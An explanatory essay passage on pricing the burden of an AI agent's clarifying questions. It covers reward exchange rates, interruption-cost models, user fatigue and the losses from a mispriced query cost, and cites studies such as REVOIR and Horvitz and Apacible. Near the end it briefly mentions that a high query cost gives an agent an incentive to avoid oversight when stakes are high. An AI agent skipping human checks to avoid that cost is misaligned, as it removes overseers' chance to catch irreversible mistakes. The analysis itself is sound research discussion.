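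Freedman and colleagues had to choose a rate for converting dollars to reward when they applied their method to a simulated vaccine trial, with medical tests in place of teachers. They priced a symptom survey at $1.20, for ten minutes at the US federal minimum wage, and two kinds of COVID-19 test at $42 and $62. They report multiplying these prices by 0.05, but the costs they list (0.006, 0.21 and 0.31) correspond to 0.005. The reward was 8 for a patient with no symptoms and 3 for one with a cough, so preventing a cough was worth $100 at a rate of 0.05 and $1,000 at 0.005.

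Even the right exchange rate can't correct a reward that omits a goal. In the same trial, an agent that assigned patients at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than active teacher selection. It avoided the cost of testing but didn't find out which vaccine worked best, a main purpose of the trial that the reward didn't include.

An agent that subtracts the time a question takes from the information it gains needs an exchange rate between minutes and bits. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing information by time, so its learner chooses the kind of question with the most expected information per second. The researchers timed real people using three ways to teach the learner which words are positive, then used simulated answers to count how many questions it needed to reach 75% accuracy. They multiplied the time per question by the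 number of questions to get the total time.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Treating every question as equally burdensome would therefore favour ranking. The learner can't use information per second to decide when to stop, because even a nearly useless question provides some information. The researchers' learner stops when its uncertainty falls below a preset level, so someone still has to decide how much certainty is worth the time.

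### Where an exchange rate can come from

The user can set the rate, as in REVOIR. Most people can judge how many words they are willing to read or write, but the formula converts this budget into an exchange rate they may not have intended. A message twice as long as the budget incurs a penalty of 1, the same size as the reward for a perfect answer. With a writing budget of 50 words, writing 100 words would therefore cancel the benefit of a perfect answer.

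Horvitz and Apacible asked users how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. Their system estimates the expected cost of interruption as

$$\mathrm{ECI} = \sum_j p(A_j \mid E)\,u(D_i, A_j)$$

*A*<sub>*j*</sub> is a state the person may be in, such as concentrating or talking to a colleague. *E* is the evidence from their computer, calendar, microphone and camera. The amount *u*(*D*<sub>*i*</sub>, *A*<sub>*j*</sub>) is what they would pay to avoid interruption *D*<sub>*i*</sub> in that state. Suppose someone would pay $4 to avoid a phone call while concentrating and $0.50 at other times. If the system is 80% sure they are concentrating, a call has an expected cost of $3.30.

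Asking people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption measures its burden in money, which can also measure many of the mistakes a question could prevent. But people don't have to pay the amounts they name, and a richer person may name a higher amount for the same irritation. Differences in wealth matter less for an agent with one user than for one that chooses whom to ask.

Asking people how busy they are interrupts them, so Horvitz and Apacible tried to infer it from behaviour. They recorded two people at work for five hours each. Each person then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They trained a model to predict these labels from the person's computer use, calendar, sounds and head position. It was right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common label.

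The model would probably do worse on a new day. The researchers divided the recordings into two-second periods and picked the test periods at random from the same sessions as the training data. The first person's label changed only 202 times in 9,384 periods, so most test periods came within seconds of training periods with the same label.

The models also transferred badly between people. When tested on the other person, each was right only about 30% of the time, which was worse than always guessing that person's most common label. A model trained on data from both of them and a third person did better, with accuracies of 55% and 66% for the two. Even a perfect model of this kind would identify only a person's state, and that person would still have to put a dollar value on it.

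Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, measured the cost of an interruption by how long people took to resume their task. This measure doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it would miss other costs, such as the added stress that Mark and colleagues found in people who worked faster when interrupted.

An agent could also learn the rate from the questions a person chooses to answer. If they answer a question worth 4 points and skip a similar one worth 2, the burden of answering is probably between 2 and 4 points. This works only if the person can judge what each answer is worth, and approval fatigue suggests that people often stop considering each request.

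### Why a constant cost doesn't add up

If every question costs the same, ten questions cost ten times as much as one, whatever their order. The order matters if people's answers become less accurate as they tire. In the A-or-B example, the question is worth 20*q* − 14, where *q* is the share of answers that are right. Suppose *q* starts at 90% and falls by 2 percentage points with each question. The question is then worth 4 if the agent asks it first, 2 if sixth, and nothing if eleventh, when accuracy has fallen to 70%.

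Suppose the agent also has ten trivial questions with the same probabilities but a tenth of the stakes. Each is worth 2*q* − 1.4, or 0.4 when the person is fresh.

| Order | Value of the A-or-B question | Value of the ten trivial questions | Total before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-or-B question first | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| A-or-B question last | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The agent asks eleven questions either way, so a constant *c* gives both orders the same total cost. But asking the trivial questions first loses more than half the value.

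The agent may not be able to ask the important question first, because it may not come up until later. The full cost of an early question is then

$$c_{\text{full}} = c + d \sum_j S_j$$

where *d* is the drop in accuracy it causes and *S*<sub>*j*</sub> is the difference between a right and a wrong action for each later question. One trivial question reduces the value of the A-or-B question by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, as much as the trivial answer is worth at best. If *c* is 0.1, an agent that uses only the constant cost expects to gain 0.3 from the first trivial question, but it really loses 0.1. It should skip all ten.

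An agent that doesn't account for the fatigue does even worse. If accuracy falls to 60% and the agent still assumes 90%, it follows the answer and earns 2 on average before the query cost, compared with the 4 it would have earned by acting without asking.

The fall from 90% to 70% over ten questions is an illustration, and surveys suggest that the real drop is often much smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that fatigue can make answers less reliable, but practice can make people more accurate. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a model predicted 70.1% of people's choices in early tasks and 69.1% in late ones. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study in which beef buyers each made 22 choices, cites a review of five datasets that found no fatigue.

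People's answers can change even when their accuracy is stable. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns, and their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger as they went. The researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses were tired or had become clearer about what they wanted.

If accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points per question, an early question reduces the value of the A-or-B question by 0.02, so a constant cost is a reasonable approximation. But the people in these surveys had set aside time to answer. People who have to answer while they work may tire sooner, as Anthropic's testers seemed to when they approved commands.

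### When the price is wrong

Suppose a question really costs 2, but the designer has to guess the query cost *c* and sets it ten times too low, at 0.2, or ten times too high, at 20. The agent is again 70% sure the person wants A, and the person would answer a question correctly.

| Result of a wrong action | Best choice | Loss if *c* is 0.2 | Loss if *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person corrects it for 2 | Act | 1.4 | 0 |
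| Permanently loses 40, and the agent can wait | Ask | 0 | 8 |
| Permanently loses 40, and the agent can't wait | Ask | 0 | 13 |

A high penalty for asking a question makes the agent guess or do nothing when mistakes are irreversible, while a low penalty does no harm. If mistakes are easy to fix, the penalty can be high without doing harm, and setting it low leads to unnecessary questions.

The two errors also differ in how large a loss they can cause. A wrong assigned cost changes the agent's decision only if the value of information lies between the assigned cost and the true cost. Assigning too low a cost can therefore lose at most the true cost of the question, which is 2 here. Assigning too high a cost can lose far more. If a wrong action loses 1,000 and the agent can't wait, an assigned cost high enough to stop the agent from asking loses 301. If the agent can wait at no cost, the loss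 is still only 8.

Small losses can add up, however. Consider​ing an agent that uses the same query cost for every decision, and an irreversible mistake that loses 40, the agent loses more in total with a cost of 0.2 than with a cost of 20 if it makes more than about nine easily corrected decisions for each irreversible one that can't wait. The unnecessary questions it asks at 0.2 may also tire the person before the important one arrives. A designer who knows only that the true cost lies between 0.2 and 20 could use the low value for irreversible decisions and the high value for decisions that are easy to correct. This would also weaken the agent's incentive to avoid oversight when the stakes are high.

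Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how REVOIR's results depend on the price of a question. They scored each method on ambiguous questions as

$$\text{correctness} - \alpha \times \text{number of clarifications}$$

For each value of α, each method used the settings that gave it its highest score. Among the methods that asked questions, REVOIR did best when α was above 0.008 if its first answer was final, and above 0.002 if the user could correct it.

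Their results for separate budgets also show how much a wrong price would lose. When the first answer was final, quadrupling the smallest budget raised the number of questions from 1.9 to 5.6, but correctness only from 0.537 to 0.553. Subtracting the cost of those questions gives:

| True cost of a question, α | Score with the smallest budget | Score with the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.535 | 0.548 |
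| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.442 |

A question budget that is too small when each question is a light burden loses about 0.01, while one that is too large when each question is a heavy burden loses nearly 0.06. Asking too many questions is the worse mistake in this test because the extra answers improve correctness so little.

The designer doesn't need to know α precisely. Of the seven budgets tested, the smallest gives the best score whenever α is above about 0.006. Above about 0.022, answering without asking anything is better still. These limits are rough, because correctness didn't rise steadily with the budget. The designer would still have to learn from real users whether the burden of a question is more or less than 0.022.
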